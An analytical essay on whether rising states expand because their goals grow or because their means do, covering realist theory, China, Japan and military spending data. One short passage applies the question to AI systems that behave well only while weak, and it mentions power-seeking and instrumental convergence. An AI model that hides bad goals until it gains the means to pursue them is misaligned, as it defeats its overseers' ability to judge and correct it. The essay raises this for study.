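# Do rising powers want more, or can they simply do more? Changed goals and new means in states and AI systems

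## The question and the terms it uses

States that grow stronger usually become more active abroad. They build larger armed forces, take on commitments far from home, and claim vital interests in places and issues they used to pay little attention to. Scholars of international relations have documented this pattern among great powers over several centuries, but they disagree about its cause. A state that does more abroad may want more than it used to, or it may want the same things and only now have the strength to pursue them.

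### What happens when states grow stronger

Growth here means growth in relative power, meaning a state's military, economic and technological capabilities compared with those of other states. A country whose economy doubles while its neighbours' economies triple becomes richer but loses relative power. Some political scientists use "power" to mean influence, as in Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B when A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, reports a good reason to avoid that usage. If we infer power from outcomes, we cannot use it to explain those outcomes, because "powerful states get their way more often" would be true by definition.

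Rose was reviewing a group of historical studies, and he named their common approach neoclassical realism. Its central prediction is that relative power sets the scale and ambition of a state's foreign policy over the long term, so states seek more influence abroad as they rise and cut back as they decline. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Rose quotes, had earlier found "a very clear connection in the long run" between the economic fortunes of great powers and their military standing. The connection is loose over shorter periods. Aaron Friedberg's study of Britain around 1900 found that officials responded haphazardly to relative decline, ignoring some weaknesses and papering over others. Leaders act on the power they believe they have, and governments differ in how much of the nation's wealth they can use.

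Statistical work on military reach supports the same conclusion, with exceptions. Markowitz (2013), in *Going the Distance*, argued that states project force more often and farther from home as they become wealthier or as doing so becomes cheaper. Using data on the state system from 1870 to 1936 and on all militarized disputes between states from 1870 to 2000, the study found that both frequency and distance depend on the cost. Yet some powerful states never build forces for distant use. Markowitz and Fariss (2018), in *Power, proximity, and democracy*, proposed that states build such forces when they face a competitive geopolitical environment. Fordham (2011), in *Who wants to be a major power?*, examined military spending and diplomatic activity and concluded that potential power alone does not explain why some states adopt the foreign policy of a major power. International threats and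 expanding economic interests trigger this change, and they seem to lead to different kinds of mobilization.

This kind of trigger is compatible with either account of what the state wants. Growing overseas trade might give a government more to protect under the goals it already had. It might also enrich merchants and shipowners until they replace the landowners who ran the government and bring different goals.

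### Two explanations

The new-means explanation is that a state's ends, the things it values for their own sake, stay the same while its growing power puts more of them within reach. A weak state may care a great deal about keeping hostile fleets off its trade routes but build no navy because it can't afford one. After thirty years of growth, it can afford the navy and builds it. Similarly, a person who starts travelling abroad after a pay rise may always have wanted to travel, and it would then be a mistake to conclude that the money created the wish. Robert Gilpin similarly wrote that a richer and stronger state selects "a larger bundle of security and welfare goals".

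The changed-ends explanation is that a state's rise alters what it values. The traveller may not have wanted to go anywhere until the better job brought colleagues who talked about their trips, and may now care about seeing the world for its own sake, not only to keep up with them. Similarly, government officials used to success may come to prize leadership or prestige that their predecessors in a poorer country would have thought pointless. Or growth may shift control of the state to people who wanted different things all along.

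Both explanations can be partly right about the same state, and an outside observer sees the same warships and ultimatums in either case. A government that wrongly predicts what another state will do may have misjudged that state's goals or the situation it faced, and even afterwards it is often hard to tell which. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misread one another, argued that when the surprise is unpleasant, decision-makers usually conclude that they had the goals wrong. If he was right, officials watching a rival expand will tend to blame its goals even where only its budget has changed.

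A rising power may still be a threat if the new-means explanation is correct. A state may have wanted to dominate its region for a century but lacked the army to do it. Once it has that army, its neighbours have good reason to worry, even though its goals have not changed.

### Ends, means, strategies and interests

Means are the resources and options a state can use to pursue its ends, such as money, ships, allies or a useful location. A strategy is a plan for using means to reach ends. Interests are the particular places, issues and outcomes that a state treats as worth effort.

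Suppose a government values the survival of its country, which depends on imported grain. Its strategy is to patrol the grain route with its fleet, which gives it an interest in a harbour halfway along, where the ships refuel. The government values the harbour only for refuelling, so the interest lapses once the fleet has ships with a longer range. Its end, the country's survival, stays the same. As a rough test, something is an end if the state would still want it after it had stopped being useful for anything else.

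Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), draws much the same distinction in political science terms. He defines a state's preferences as its ranking of underlying outcomes, which by definition does not depend on what other states do or threaten. Strategies, tactics and policies are the temporary positions and demands of everyday diplomacy. If conquest became easier, a state's strategy would change but its preferences would not. This distinction also fits the assumption about rationality in Moravcsik (2022) that states look for the most efficient means to their ends, whatever those ends may be.

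People use the word "interests" for both ends and intermediate aims. In Rose's account, neoclassical realists use it to mean the goals or preferences that guide a country's behaviour abroad, which sound like ends. Moravcsik points out that governments also declare an "interest" in maintaining the balance of power, containing an adversary or exercising global leadership, and he classes these as intermediate aims. So "the country's interests have grown" may mean that the country values new things, or that it is pursuing new things to serve goals it already had. "Ambition" is ambiguous in the same way. When Fareed Zakaria writes that "increased resources give rise to greater ambitions", a reader cannot tell from that sentence alone which of the two has happened.

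American policy after the Second World War shows why this matters. Melvyn Leffler's history of the Truman administration, as Rose summarizes it, traces officials' worries about the Soviet Union partly to the growth of American strength. Officials feared a possible future challenge to the country's wider environment more than any immediate attack. Rose adds that only the greatest powers are able to view their interests so expansively, and that the United States had not done so earlier, when its ideals and institutions were the same. This fits the new-means explanation, but unchanged ideals and institutions are only indirect evidence of unchanged ends. A country can keep its constitution and its creed and still come to value world leadership for its own sake.

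It is also hard to speak of a state's ends because a state has no single mind. Moravcsik treats the state as a representative institution that coalitions of individuals and groups capture and recapture, and whose officials act on the preferences of whichever groups it represents. On this view, a state's ends can change when it comes to represent different citizens, even if no citizen has changed their mind. For predicting the state's conduct, this is a change of ends like any other.

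### Intentions about ends and intentions about means

Most of the debate about rising powers uses another term, "intentions". Jervis used it to mean how a state plans to reach its goals, and treated the goals themselves as a matter of motives and preferences. In this sense, a state's intentions can change completely as it grows stronger, even if its motives stay the same. In early work he also used the term to include how a state thinks it would act in a wide range of future situations, and he noted that the state itself may not know. A weak government, for example, may never have considered what it would do with a large navy.

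Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in a 2022 article that scholars should analyze intentions about ends separately from intentions about means. *Problems with Revisionism*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), gives her definitions. Outcome intentions concern "what one wants to bring about, accomplish or attain". Process intentions concern the methods a country prefers and the factors that shape its view of how best to reach its goals. She distinguishes both from looser notions such as aspirations and motives, because an intention in her sense involves a deliberate plan. She also holds that a state's intentions differ between issues and even within one, so "what does China want?" may have no single answer.

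Separating ends from means matters because one may upset other states more than the other. Mastro gives the example of Kosovo, which wanted to change the territorial status quo and did so by declaring independence in 2008, a means she regards as legitimate. A country may also pursue an unobjectionable aim, such as economic growth, by occupying a resource-rich neighbour.

Mastro's *Chinese Intentions in the South China Sea* applied the method to waters that China disputes with several neighbours. From official documents, leaders' speeches, behaviour and military capabilities, she concluded that China wants de facto control, meaning sovereignty over the disputed islands and the ability to dictate the rules in the surrounding sea. At the time of her study, China relied mainly on economic, political and indirect military methods, "perhaps because its military capabilities fall short". She left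 open whether those methods would change once Beijing had better military options. If they do, an observer might conclude that China has become newly aggressive, even though it would be using new means to pursue an aim Mastro had already identified. She was less sure whether China would one day also demand formal legal recognition of its sovereignty. Such a demand would be much harder to classify, since it could be a new aim or an old one that had been too damaging to voice.

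Mastro's outcome intentions are not quite ends in the strict sense, however. She connects control of the South China Sea to China's security and prosperity and to the Communist Party's legitimacy, which suggests that Beijing values control at least partly as a means to these. Jervis similarly argues in *Psychology and Security* that rival states can have sharply conflicting goals because each is seeking security. A goal that looks final may turn out, on deeper analysis, to be a means to something else. Evidence that a state has adopted a new goal is therefore weak evidence that its ends have changed, unless we know why it wants that goal.

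### Why the answer matters

If ends are fixed, knowing them helps to predict what a state will do at a level of power it has not yet reached, such as when it has twice the budget and fewer rivals able to stop it. Rising powers may make a similar forecast about themselves, since Mastro thinks they probably allow for their expected future strength when they set their current ambitions. If ends change with power, a state's current ends are no longer a reliable basis for the forecast. A rival could accurately understand what a state values today, reach a settlement that satisfies it, and find twenty years later that the settlement no longer does.

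Mastro's position lies between these. She thinks current intentions are largely knowable, but future ones less so because states have not formed them yet. She expects future intentions to depend largely on the results of pursuing current ones. Sebastian Rosato is more pessimistic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, so competition among great powers will remain the norm. His doubt about behaviour applies especially to weak states. A government that could not have acted anyway gives up little by holding back, so its record does not show what it would do if it could.

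In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan challenge the conventional view that China is a rising hegemon eager to replace the United States. They draw on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, and analyze the use of phrases such as "struggle" and "rise of the East, decline of the West". If their reading is right, it describes what China's leaders want at China's present level of power. How far it holds for a stronger China depends on whether a state's goals change as it gains power.

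The question also arises for AI systems that behave well while they can do little. They may have acceptable goals, or they may only lack the means to pursue bad ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that it matters more that artificial agents have the right goals as they become more capable and more widely deployed. Misalignment is a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it remains unclear whether current research on misalignment will suffice as capabilities grow.

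## The case that fixed goals explain expansion

Gilpin (1981) gives the fullest statement of the new-means explanation in *War and Change in World Politics*. Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, borrowed his reasoning from economics. When a household starts buying more meat, an economist first checks whether its income has risen or the price has fallen, and supposes that its tastes have changed only if neither has happened. Gilpin treated states in much the same way, with power in place of income. He argued that a state tries to change the international system when its relative power has grown or when change takes fewer resources than before, and that it continues until the burdens of further change would outweigh the benefits.

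### Trading security against welfare

Political realists, who put competition for power at the centre of world politics, thought that states most wanted security and power, while their critics thought that modern governments cared more about economic stability and the welfare of their people. Gilpin objected to ranking these goals, because a state with limited resources can get more of one only by giving up some of another. Security comes first in the sense that losing it endangers everything else, but governments still don't spend all their resources on the army.

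Gilpin described a state's goals with indifference curves. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that an actor values equally. If a state values a large army and modest living standards as much as a smaller army and higher living standards, both combinations lie on the same curve. Curves farther from the origin represent better outcomes, and the state picks the point on the highest curve its resources allow. Gilpin admitted that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to draw such curves even for one person, let alone for a whole society. He used them only to make the trade-off clear.

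When a state becomes richer and more powerful, it can reach a higher curve, where it will normally have more security and more welfare than before. The state has moved to a new position on the map of curves, but the map itself, which represents its preferences, is the same. This is the simplest form of the new-means explanation. Economists call it an income effect, meaning a change in what someone chooses when they have more resources and the same preferences.

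Gilpin discussed changes in the slope of the indifference curves, which measures how much welfare the state would give up for a little more security. If a new ruling coalition cares more about security, it will give up more welfare for the same addition to the army. This change in slope reflects a change in the state's priorities, so it belongs to the changed-ends explanation. But Gilpin also attributed changes in slope to inventions that make conquest cheaper. In standard economics this is a confusion, because the slope depends only on what the state wants, and a cheaper weapon changes what it can afford. Cheaper conquest therefore belongs with the new-means explanation.

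### Power lowers the price of change

Growth enlarges a state's budget, and Gilpin argued that as a state's relative power increases, the relative cost of changing the international system falls. A country with forty warships can press a demand on a neighbour with six at little risk, whereas a country with five would risk its whole fleet. By the law of demand, people buy more of something when its price falls and other things stay equal, so the stronger state should be more willing to seek change. Gilpin thought this held "regardless of its goal", whether the state wants security or prosperity.

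The law of demand is about prices, however, and the income effect needs a further assumption. People buy more of most things as they get richer, but not of everything. They may take fewer buses once they can afford a car. A poor country might likewise raid its neighbours for grain and stop once it could buy the grain instead. Growth would then make it more peaceful without any change in its goals. Gilpin himself observed that conquest was the main way to become richer before the industrial revolution, and that modern industry has weakened the link between conquest and wealth. Fixed goals therefore lead to expansion only if the state wants more activity abroad as it gets richer, or if the price of that activity falls enough to outweigh the effect of higher income.

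Gilpin's *Growth and Expansion* (1981), the third chapter of the book, explains where expansion stops. Expansion brings in resources that fund more expansion, and if nothing interfered, one state would eventually rule everyone. In practice, each further step costs more and brings in less, until the next one isn't worth taking. A state that has kept the same borders for fifty years may therefore still want more, but have stopped because the costs of expanding further would exceed the gains. If it then grows stronger, further expansion becomes worthwhile and the state starts expanding again.

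### A worked example

Suppose a state divides its resources, I, between welfare at home, W, and activity abroad, S, to maximize ln W + ln(S + 40). Because of the logarithms, each additional unit of either good is worth less than the one before. The 40 stands for what the state gets from the outside world without using its own resources, such as the protection of an ocean or of a friendly country's navy.

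One more unit of welfare is worth 1/W to this state, and one more unit of activity abroad is worth 1/(S + 40). If the state has 40 units or fewer and spends them all at home, another unit at home is worth at least 1/40. The first unit spent abroad is worth 1/40, so the state gains nothing by spending abroad. With more than 40 units, it does best when the two values are equal, which happens when W = S + 40. Since W and S must add up to I, this gives S = (I − 40)/2.

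| Resources (I) | Welfare at home (W) | Activity abroad (S) | Share spent abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 40% |

As this country's resources grow from 40 to 200, it comes out of isolation and ends up spending two-fifths of them abroad, but the formula is the same in every row. The country always valued activity abroad, but while it was poor it had more urgent uses for its money. A foreign diplomat watching it grow might well conclude, wrongly, that its government had come to want more power.

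A fall in price can have the same effect without any growth. If the price of activity abroad halves, a state with resources of 40 that previously bought none will spend 10 on it and get 20 units.

A change in priorities is Gilpin's change of slope in the strict sense. In this example, it leads the state to give up things at home to do more abroad. If the price stays at its original level and resources stay at 60, but the state gives the term for activity abroad 7/3 times its former weight, it spends 30 abroad. That is as much as the state with resources of 100 spent under the old preferences, but it leaves only 30 for welfare, where the larger state had 70.

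The example proves that fixed preferences can turn an inactive state into an active one, but not that they must. Without the 40, the state would spend half its resources abroad however poor it was. If the 40 were added to W instead of S, the share spent abroad would fall as the state grew, from 83% at resources of 60 to 60% at 200, although the amount would still rise. A state that wanted only to recover one lost province would stop expanding once it had done so.

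### Whether growing states spend a larger share

Military spending is an imperfect measure of activity abroad, since some of it pays for defence at home, but it is one of the few measures that go back far enough. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001) compares military spending with economic output in France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States between 1870 and 1939, when all five industrialized rapidly. Excluding wars, the share of output spent on the military did not rise dramatically before 1913 in France, Germany or the United States, but it more than doubled in Japan. The study found no general positive relationship between output and military spending, even after allowing several years for growth to affect budgets. The best predictor of one year's military spending was the previous year's spending.

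These results count against the simplest version of the new-means explanation, in which growth alone is enough to make a state more active, but they are less of a problem for the idea that goals are fixed. In their historical case studies, Castillo and colleagues judged that fear of other states helped drive military spending in 12 of 15 cases, each covering one country in one period. A government that arms because its neighbour has armed is pursuing an old goal in worse circumstances. In the worked example, a new threat would reduce the 40, because the ocean or the friendly navy would no longer give as much protection. If it fell to 20, a state with resources of 40 would start spending 10 abroad without having grown. This also fits Fordham's finding that potential power needs a trigger.

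More recent figures at first seem to give the income effect more support. Douch and Solomon (2016), in *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI's extended military expenditure data*, studied 11 middle powers, including Australia, Canada, Italy and Sweden, from 1961 to 2014. They estimated the income elasticity of military spending, the percentage by which spending rises when national income rises by 1%. An elasticity above one means the military's share of national income grows as the country gets richer, as it does in the worked example. Their long-run estimates ranged from 1.2 to 2.03, depending on how they measured threats. They concluded that military power is partly a status good, something countries buy for the standing it gives them.

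These estimates call for caution for two reasons. When Douch and Solomon split the period, they found an elasticity of only 0.6 for 1961–1990, against 1.51 for the years after. Their main estimates also hold other government spending constant, which growing countries rarely do. If that spending rose at the same rate as national income, its negative effect in their models would bring the combined elasticity below one in every version, and the military's share of national income would shrink with growth. Even a high elasticity would not show that a wish for status was new. A country may have wanted status all along but, like the poor state in the example, had more urgent things to buy.

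### A theory with two fixed goals

Palmer and Morgan's *A Theory of Foreign Policy* (2006) presents a formal theory based on a similar trade-off, in which every state pursues the same two goods, maintenance (protecting the parts of the existing world it likes) and change (altering the parts it dislikes). Every policy uses up time, money or soldiers, so a state has to choose a mixture of the two.

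Palmer and Morgan also assume that keeping things as they are is easier than changing them. A weak state can often defend an arrangement it likes but can rarely overturn one it dislikes, so it achieves more by putting its resources into maintenance. A strong state is comparatively better at change. As a state gains power, it has more resources and can use them more effectively for change, so Palmer and Morgan expect it to put a larger share of its new resources into change than it did of its old ones. They predict that rising states will be the most likely to start conflicts and will also give more foreign aid, which is another way of changing how others behave.

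Morgan and Palmer (1997), in *A two-good theory of foreign policy*, had tested an earlier version on data about militarized disputes between states. They treated starting a dispute as a sign that a state was seeking change, and responding in kind as a sign that it was seeking security. They expected weak states gaining power to be the most likely to seek security, and strong states gaining power to be the most likely to seek change. The data generally supported their hypotheses, although they thought the theory needed some modification. This is useful evidence that power and conduct are related as a theory of fixed goals predicts. It can't show that the goals were fixed, because a state whose ambitions had grown along with its power might also start more disputes.

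The goals in this theory are also very general. "Change" could mean ending the slave trade or annexing a neighbour, and a state could switch from one to the other while still counting as a seeker of change. Palmer and Morgan accept that preferences can change. They explain the end of New Zealand's alliance with the United States in 1985 by the election of a government that placed more value on independence from American policy. New Zealand's priorities had changed without the country becoming a great power.

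### Influence is useful for most goals

Rose reports that the neoclassical realists, the school he named, make a broader claim. They argue that states are likely to want more influence over the outside world rather than less, however they define their interests, and to pursue it as far as they can. They reason from international anarchy, the absence of any government above states. Since nobody else will guarantee a state's surroundings, it tries to control and shape them itself. Fareed Zakaria, a member of this school, calls states "influence-maximizers".

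The claim is plausible because influence abroad can help governments with very different goals. A government of merchants wants foreign ports to stay open. A government of believers may want to protect people of the same faith who live under other rulers. Even a government that only wants its country left alone would like its neighbours to be too friendly or too weak to interfere. Researchers make a similar argument about AI systems, called instrumental convergence.

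Gilpin quotes a related argument by Benjamin Cohen, which compares states to firms in a market with only a few sellers. A firm with only one strategy goes out of business if that strategy fails, and a state in the same position may disappear or have to give up some of its most important values. Both should therefore widen their options, and a state's power determines how many options it has. This gives a government a reason to want power before it knows how it will use it.

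If this is right, an outside observer can predict, without knowing a state's goals, that it will become more active as it grows. This is the main attraction of the new-means explanation. But a state that wants more influence may not be willing to give up what it would take to get it. The merchants, for example, may decide that a navy would cost more than the trade it protected. Randall Schweller, another neoclassical realist, thought the assumption about influence was too narrow and wanted theories of foreign policy to allow for a wider range of preferences. Two states that grow at the same rate may then behave quite differently, even if neither changes its goals.

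### States that only want to survive

The security version of the argument assumes even less about what states want. Offensive realists, most famously John Mearsheimer, hold that a state may expand even if it wants only to survive. In Mearsheimer's view, such a state starts with defensive aims, but the lack of a higher authority to protect it can push it to act like an aggressor.

Suppose two states lie on either side of a strait. Neither wants the strait for its own sake, but whoever holds it could cut off the other's food supply. While both are weak, neither can take it. When one grows stronger, it has to consider that its rival may be the stronger one in twenty years. It can't be sure what the rival will intend by then, and no court or police force will protect it. So it seizes the strait while it can. Its goal was survival throughout, and only its ability to act on its fears changed.

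Gilpin makes the same point in general terms. Power is relative, so one state's gain is another's loss, and a state that passes up a chance to grow may see a competitor take it. He draws on John Herz's security dilemma, in which each group arms to protect itself, making the others less secure, so they arm too.

States respond strongly to danger. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, estimated how likely each of 165 countries was to become involved in a deadly dispute with another state between 1950 and 2000. When that probability rose by one percentage point, military spending rose by about 3%, controlling for national output. This supports the first half of the offensive realists' argument, that states care about their safety and will pay for it. It does not show that threatened states go on to expand,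 since they could spend the money on fortifications.

### When more power makes a state less safe

Defensive realists object that expansion is often a bad way to become secure. Other states respond to a growing power by building up their own forces and joining together against it, which political scientists call balancing. If balancing is likely, a state that wants only to survive should stop expanding well before it dominates its region, and the security version can't explain why some states keep expanding.

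Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* offers a way to combine the two positions. He defines power as a state's capabilities relative to others' and security as the state's probability of survival, and argues that the relationship between them changes direction twice.

While a state is weak, more power makes it safer. It becomes a more useful ally, and organizing against it becomes too much trouble for its enemies. Later its allies worry less about the common enemy and more about the control their strongest partner has over them. Some of them leave, neutral states join the other side, and more power now makes the state less safe. Fiammenghi puts this turning point at roughly one-third of the military capabilities in the system. If the state's share reaches about 45%, opposing it becomes hopeless. Other states then side with it, which political scientists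 call bandwagoning, and its security rises again. In principle the figure should be 50%, but coalitions are hard to organize and never use their full strength.

France illustrates the first turning point. By Fiammenghi's account, it was most secure in 1739–40, although it was not overwhelmingly strong. In 1807, under Napoleon, it was the strongest power in Europe and in growing danger. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain and Russia each had the potential to dominate Europe, but both held back. Fiammenghi argues that they were near the top of the curve, where gaining more power would mainly have made them enemies.

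The curve answers part of the objection. A state whose only goal is survival should expand when it is weak and may stop when it is strong, so restraint is no more evidence of changed goals than expansion is. Such a state also has a reason to keep expanding past one-third. It cannot safely stay at the top of the curve, because new rivals appear and old ones recover. If it gets through the dangerous stretch, it could end up more secure than ever. Fiammenghi therefore considers expanding further and stopping equally rational.

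A rising state can also try to reduce the danger. It can hide its aims, win others over with an attractive ideology, or pay them. Fiammenghi's example of successful payment is American aid for Europe's recovery after the Second World War. Such aid is itself a large commitment abroad, so even a state that avoids conquest may become much more active as it grows. But other states can work out that the money may stop once they can no longer resist, which gives them reason to resist early.

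On this reply, a state that cares only about survival could expand past the first turning point, but is unlikely to. To reach 45% it must pass through the range in which it is most likely to provoke a coalition against it, and many would-be conquerors of Europe were defeated in that range. The percentages are also rough. The one-third figure comes from a study of continental powers in Europe by Jack Levy and William Thompson, and Fiammenghi presents it as a first approximation. In later work on naval powers, Levy and Thompson found that other states rarely balanced against them, and did so even less as they grew stronger. Fiammenghi sets that work aside because some of its leading naval powers, such as Portugal, were never close to dominating anyone. If the naval findings are right, though, a rising sea power may face little or no danger in the middle range, and the defensive realists' objection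 would apply mainly to states with large armies and close neighbours.

The objection is also much weaker if states want things besides survival. Gilpin thought that security was seldom a state's highest goal. A government that values trade, territory or the spread of its religion may accept a somewhat greater risk of war to get more of them, just as it accepts a smaller army to pay for schools. Such a state may have been willing to give up some security to expand long before it had the power to do so.

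## The case that goals themselves grow

A change in a growing state's conduct proves little by itself about whether its goals have changed, because the state may have had the same goals all along and lacked the means to pursue them. To argue that growth changes goals, we need to identify something growth does to a state besides increasing its means, and explain how that alters what the state wants. Political scientists have proposed several such effects, and some are much clearer cases of changed goals than others.

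### Why power may not be enough

Fordham found that potential power needs a trigger, and that foreign threats and economic interests push states toward different kinds of mobilization. This suggests that growth does not simply let states do more of everything, because in that case the trigger should not matter much. However, Fordham measured military capabilities and diplomatic activity rather than what governments value, so the result is consistent with changed goals but does not establish them.

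Some older realists also treated a state's attitude as separate from its strength. *Why Are Revisionist States Revisionist?* (Rynning and Ringsmose, 2008) recounts that A.F.K. Organski expected the greatest wars when a new power had caught up with the leading state and was also dissatisfied with the existing order. On this view, two equally strong challengers could behave quite differently. Critics replied that these realists listed possible goals, such as power, security and glory, but could not say when or why a state would switch from one to another. Anarchy and human nature, the two causes these realists relied on, are the same everywhere and so can't explain differences between states.

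### New things to protect

Changes in trade may explain why a country's goals grow. A country that trades little has few citizens and little property abroad. As the country grows, its companies go abroad for oil, minerals and customers, and their workers go with them. Some settle in dangerous places, and eventually someone attacks them or a war traps them. The government then comes under pressure to act in countries it used to ignore.

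Ratner (2011), in *The Emergent Security Threats Reshaping China's Rise*, applied this reasoning to China. He thought American analysts focused too much on Beijing's strategic intentions, because present intentions are a poor guide to how a government will respond to threats it has not yet met. The Chinese Communist Party wanted above all to stay in power. To do that it needed economic growth, and Chinese firms expanded into Nigeria, Sudan and Kazakhstan as the economy grew. After riots in the western Chinese city of Urumqi in July 2009, al Qaeda's North African branch promised to attack Chinese workers and businesses across northwest Africa. In Zambia, where Chinese companies had invested heavily in copper, an opposition leader ran for president on an anti-Chinese platform and won the capital. China also came to depend on fragile governments that sold it raw materials, which gave it a stake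 in keeping them in office. Ratner expected such threats to change Chinese foreign policy regardless of Beijing's plans.

Soon afterwards civil war broke out in Libya, and China had to evacuate about 36,000 of its nationals. Andrea Ghiselli's book *Protecting China's Interests Overseas* treats the evacuation as a critical moment. According to a summary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, he concluded from Chinese sources that the country's strategy for protecting its interests abroad was largely a response to crises. China later opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti. The political scientist David Lampton, in a review quoted by the Italian research institute T.wai (2021), found two further causes in Ghiselli's account: military instruments tend to follow economic activity, and government agencies have interests of their own. Xi Jinping's concept of national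 security, which he introduced in 2014, has also widened and now includes overseas interests, the deep sea and outer space, according to The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia*.

For the most part, China does not seem to have acquired a new goal here. Chinese governments presumably cared about their citizens' lives in 1970 too, but few of those citizens were in Libya. The same goal, protecting nationals and the growth that keeps the Party in office, leads to new commitments once China has more to lose in more places. Someone who thinks goals stay fixed can accept nearly everything Ratner and Ghiselli report.

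The state does more because its exposure has grown, and exposure can grow faster than strength, so this is not quite the new-means explanation either. An observer in 1990 who knew China's goals perfectly, and its future military budget, could still have failed to predict a base in Djibouti, because that also required knowing where Chinese companies would go.

New stakes can change a state's goals at a later step, when a means becomes an end in itself. Suppose a state opens a base so that it can evacuate its citizens. Over ten years the base acquires a garrison, a budget, local allies, and officers whose careers depend on it. Politicians begin to speak of it as a sign of the country's standing, and closing it would look like a retreat. If the government keeps the base after the last of its companies has left the region, it may have come to value being there for its own sake. This could happen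 through the agencies' interests that Lampton mentions. The defender can reply that closing a base and reopening it later is expensive, so a government that expects its companies to return has a practical reason to keep it.

### New people in charge

The officers in this example want the base because they gain from it. Growth creates such groups throughout a society, but unevenly, which can change who runs the state.

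In a hypothetical country of 100 voters, 70 farm for the home market and want low taxes, and 30 work in export trades and want a navy to protect shipping. After thirty years of industrial growth, 35 farm and 65 depend on exports. Each group still wants what it wanted before, but the majority now votes for a navy. Even a man who left the farm for the factory may have the same basic need as before, a secure living, which now depends on open sea lanes. The state's priorities have changed, which is Gilpin's change of slope in the strict sense, although no individual's basic needs have.

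Coalitions can also produce ambitions that nobody held. The political scientist Jack Snyder, whose work Rynning and Ringsmose summarize, traced the overexpansion of great powers to "cartelized" political systems, in which a few groups with narrow interests hold most of the power. Each group can draw the state into ventures the country as a whole would not want. Snyder thought late and rapid industrialization tended to produce such systems.

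In a made-up example of this bargaining, three groups share control of a government, and each wants one expedition abroad. An expedition is worth 6 to the group that wants it and costs the country 9, of which each group pays 1 and the rest of the population pays 6. If the groups agree to support one another, all three expeditions go ahead. Each group gains 6 and pays 3, for a net gain of 3, while the rest of the population loses 18 and the country as a whole loses 9. Each group would have preferred its own expedition alone, for a net gain of 5. A foreign observer would think the state wants a lot of expansion, even though no one inside it wants all three expeditions.

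The simplest reply is that the goals of groups within a state stay fixed even when the state's goals change, since exporters always wanted a navy. That is little help to a neighbour that signed a treaty with the farmers' government, because the exporters who replaced that government may care little about the treaty.

A stronger reply is that growth might have produced the fleet without any change of government. Farmers who refused to pay a tenth of their income for a navy may agree to pay a fiftieth. The exporters would then get their ships through an income effect, and a historian who credited the exporters' rise to power would be mistaken. To rule this out, we would need to know whether the farmers changed their minds or were outvoted.

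The mechanism also has no fixed direction. Growth might enrich arms makers and colonial traders, or manufacturers who sell to the neighbouring country and fear a war with it. The coalition argument is therefore a good reason to expect a rising state's priorities to change, but a much weaker reason to expect them to expand.

### Wanting recognition

A state that has grown stronger seldom wants a lower status. Murray, in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, argues that foreign policy serves a state's identity as well as its material interests. A state that aspires to be a major power needs more than strength, because the established powers also have to treat it as one. Since it cannot be sure they will, it acquires the weapons associated with major powers, such as battleships, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, even when their military value is doubtful.

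In Murray's account, what happens next depends on whether the established powers accept the newcomer. If they do, they see its fleet as legitimate, but if they refuse, they see the same fleet as a sign that it plans to overturn the international order, and they arm against it. She therefore treats "revisionism" as partly a judgment that other states make about a rising power, and only partly a fact about its goals. She applies this reading to both Germany's naval ambitions before 1914 and the rise of the United States in the same period.

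Japan illustrates how being refused equal status can change what a state wants. Murray attributes its expansion in Asia in important part to the Western powers' reluctance to accept it as an equal, an explanation the political scientist Steven Ward has developed. In 1919 the Western powers turned down Japan's proposal to write racial equality into the Covenant of the League of Nations, and in 1924 the United States barred Japanese immigrants. Such rebuffs persuaded many Japanese that good behaviour would never earn them equal standing, which strengthened politicians and officers who wanted to reject the existing order. Japan's goal changed from joining that order to breaking it up. Growing power alone does not explain the change, since an equally strong Japan that had won acceptance might have stayed.

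Realists have long treated prestige as a means to other ends. Gilpin called it a "reputation for power" and thought it lets a leading state get its way without fighting. On this view, an aircraft carrier of little use in battle may still be worth having because it prevents quarrels. Murray objects that this reduces status to an accurate estimate of a state's military strength. Her best evidence is that states have taken enormous risks for recognition, sometimes with their own survival, which is hard to understand if status is only a tool for staying safe.

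When a government gambles its country's existence for rank, that counts against a theory in which survival comes first. On the realist premise that Blagden (2021) sets out, a state needs security before it can enjoy any other good, including rank. But a state's goals can be fixed and still include more than survival. As with Douch and Solomon's status good, a state may have wanted rank long before it had the means to pursue it.

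Showing that a state's wish for status is new requires evidence that it cared less about status when it was weak. Murray says many analysts see China's naval build-up as partly an effort to reclaim a status it lost during the "century of humiliation", the period from the 1840s when foreign powers repeatedly defeated it and took territory and privileges. If they are right, China presumably already wanted that status while it was weak. Japan is better evidence for changed goals, because its aim shifted from securing a place within the existing order to destroying that order.

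### Taking on a role

A role, as role theorists use the term, is broader than rank. It is a government's idea of the part its country plays among others, such as regional leader, neutral or great power, and of the conduct that goes with it. After independence in 1947, India presented itself as nonaligned, joining neither Cold War bloc, and in 1998 it declared itself a nuclear power. Growth lets a country fill roles it could not fill when it was poor. Once a government has claimed a role and other states have responded, its officials start to judge policies by whether they suit that role. They may then want things that would not have occurred to their predecessors, such as a say in distant disputes.

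In *Rising Powers and Foreign Policy Revisionism*, Thies and Nieman (2017) examined how Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have defined their roles and how they have behaved. In their framework, competition with other states pushes a rising state to revise the rules in its favour. Socialization, through which it learns what others expect of a country in its position, pushes it to fit in. Domestic politics affects how it responds to both.

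Bogdanov's 2018 Russian-language review, *Revisionist Powers and the Modern World Order*, describes two competing predictions. If a state's identity and behaviour depend only on material power, both should change sharply during periods of rapid growth. If domestic and foreign influences also matter, they should change more gradually, and not only when the distribution of power shifts.

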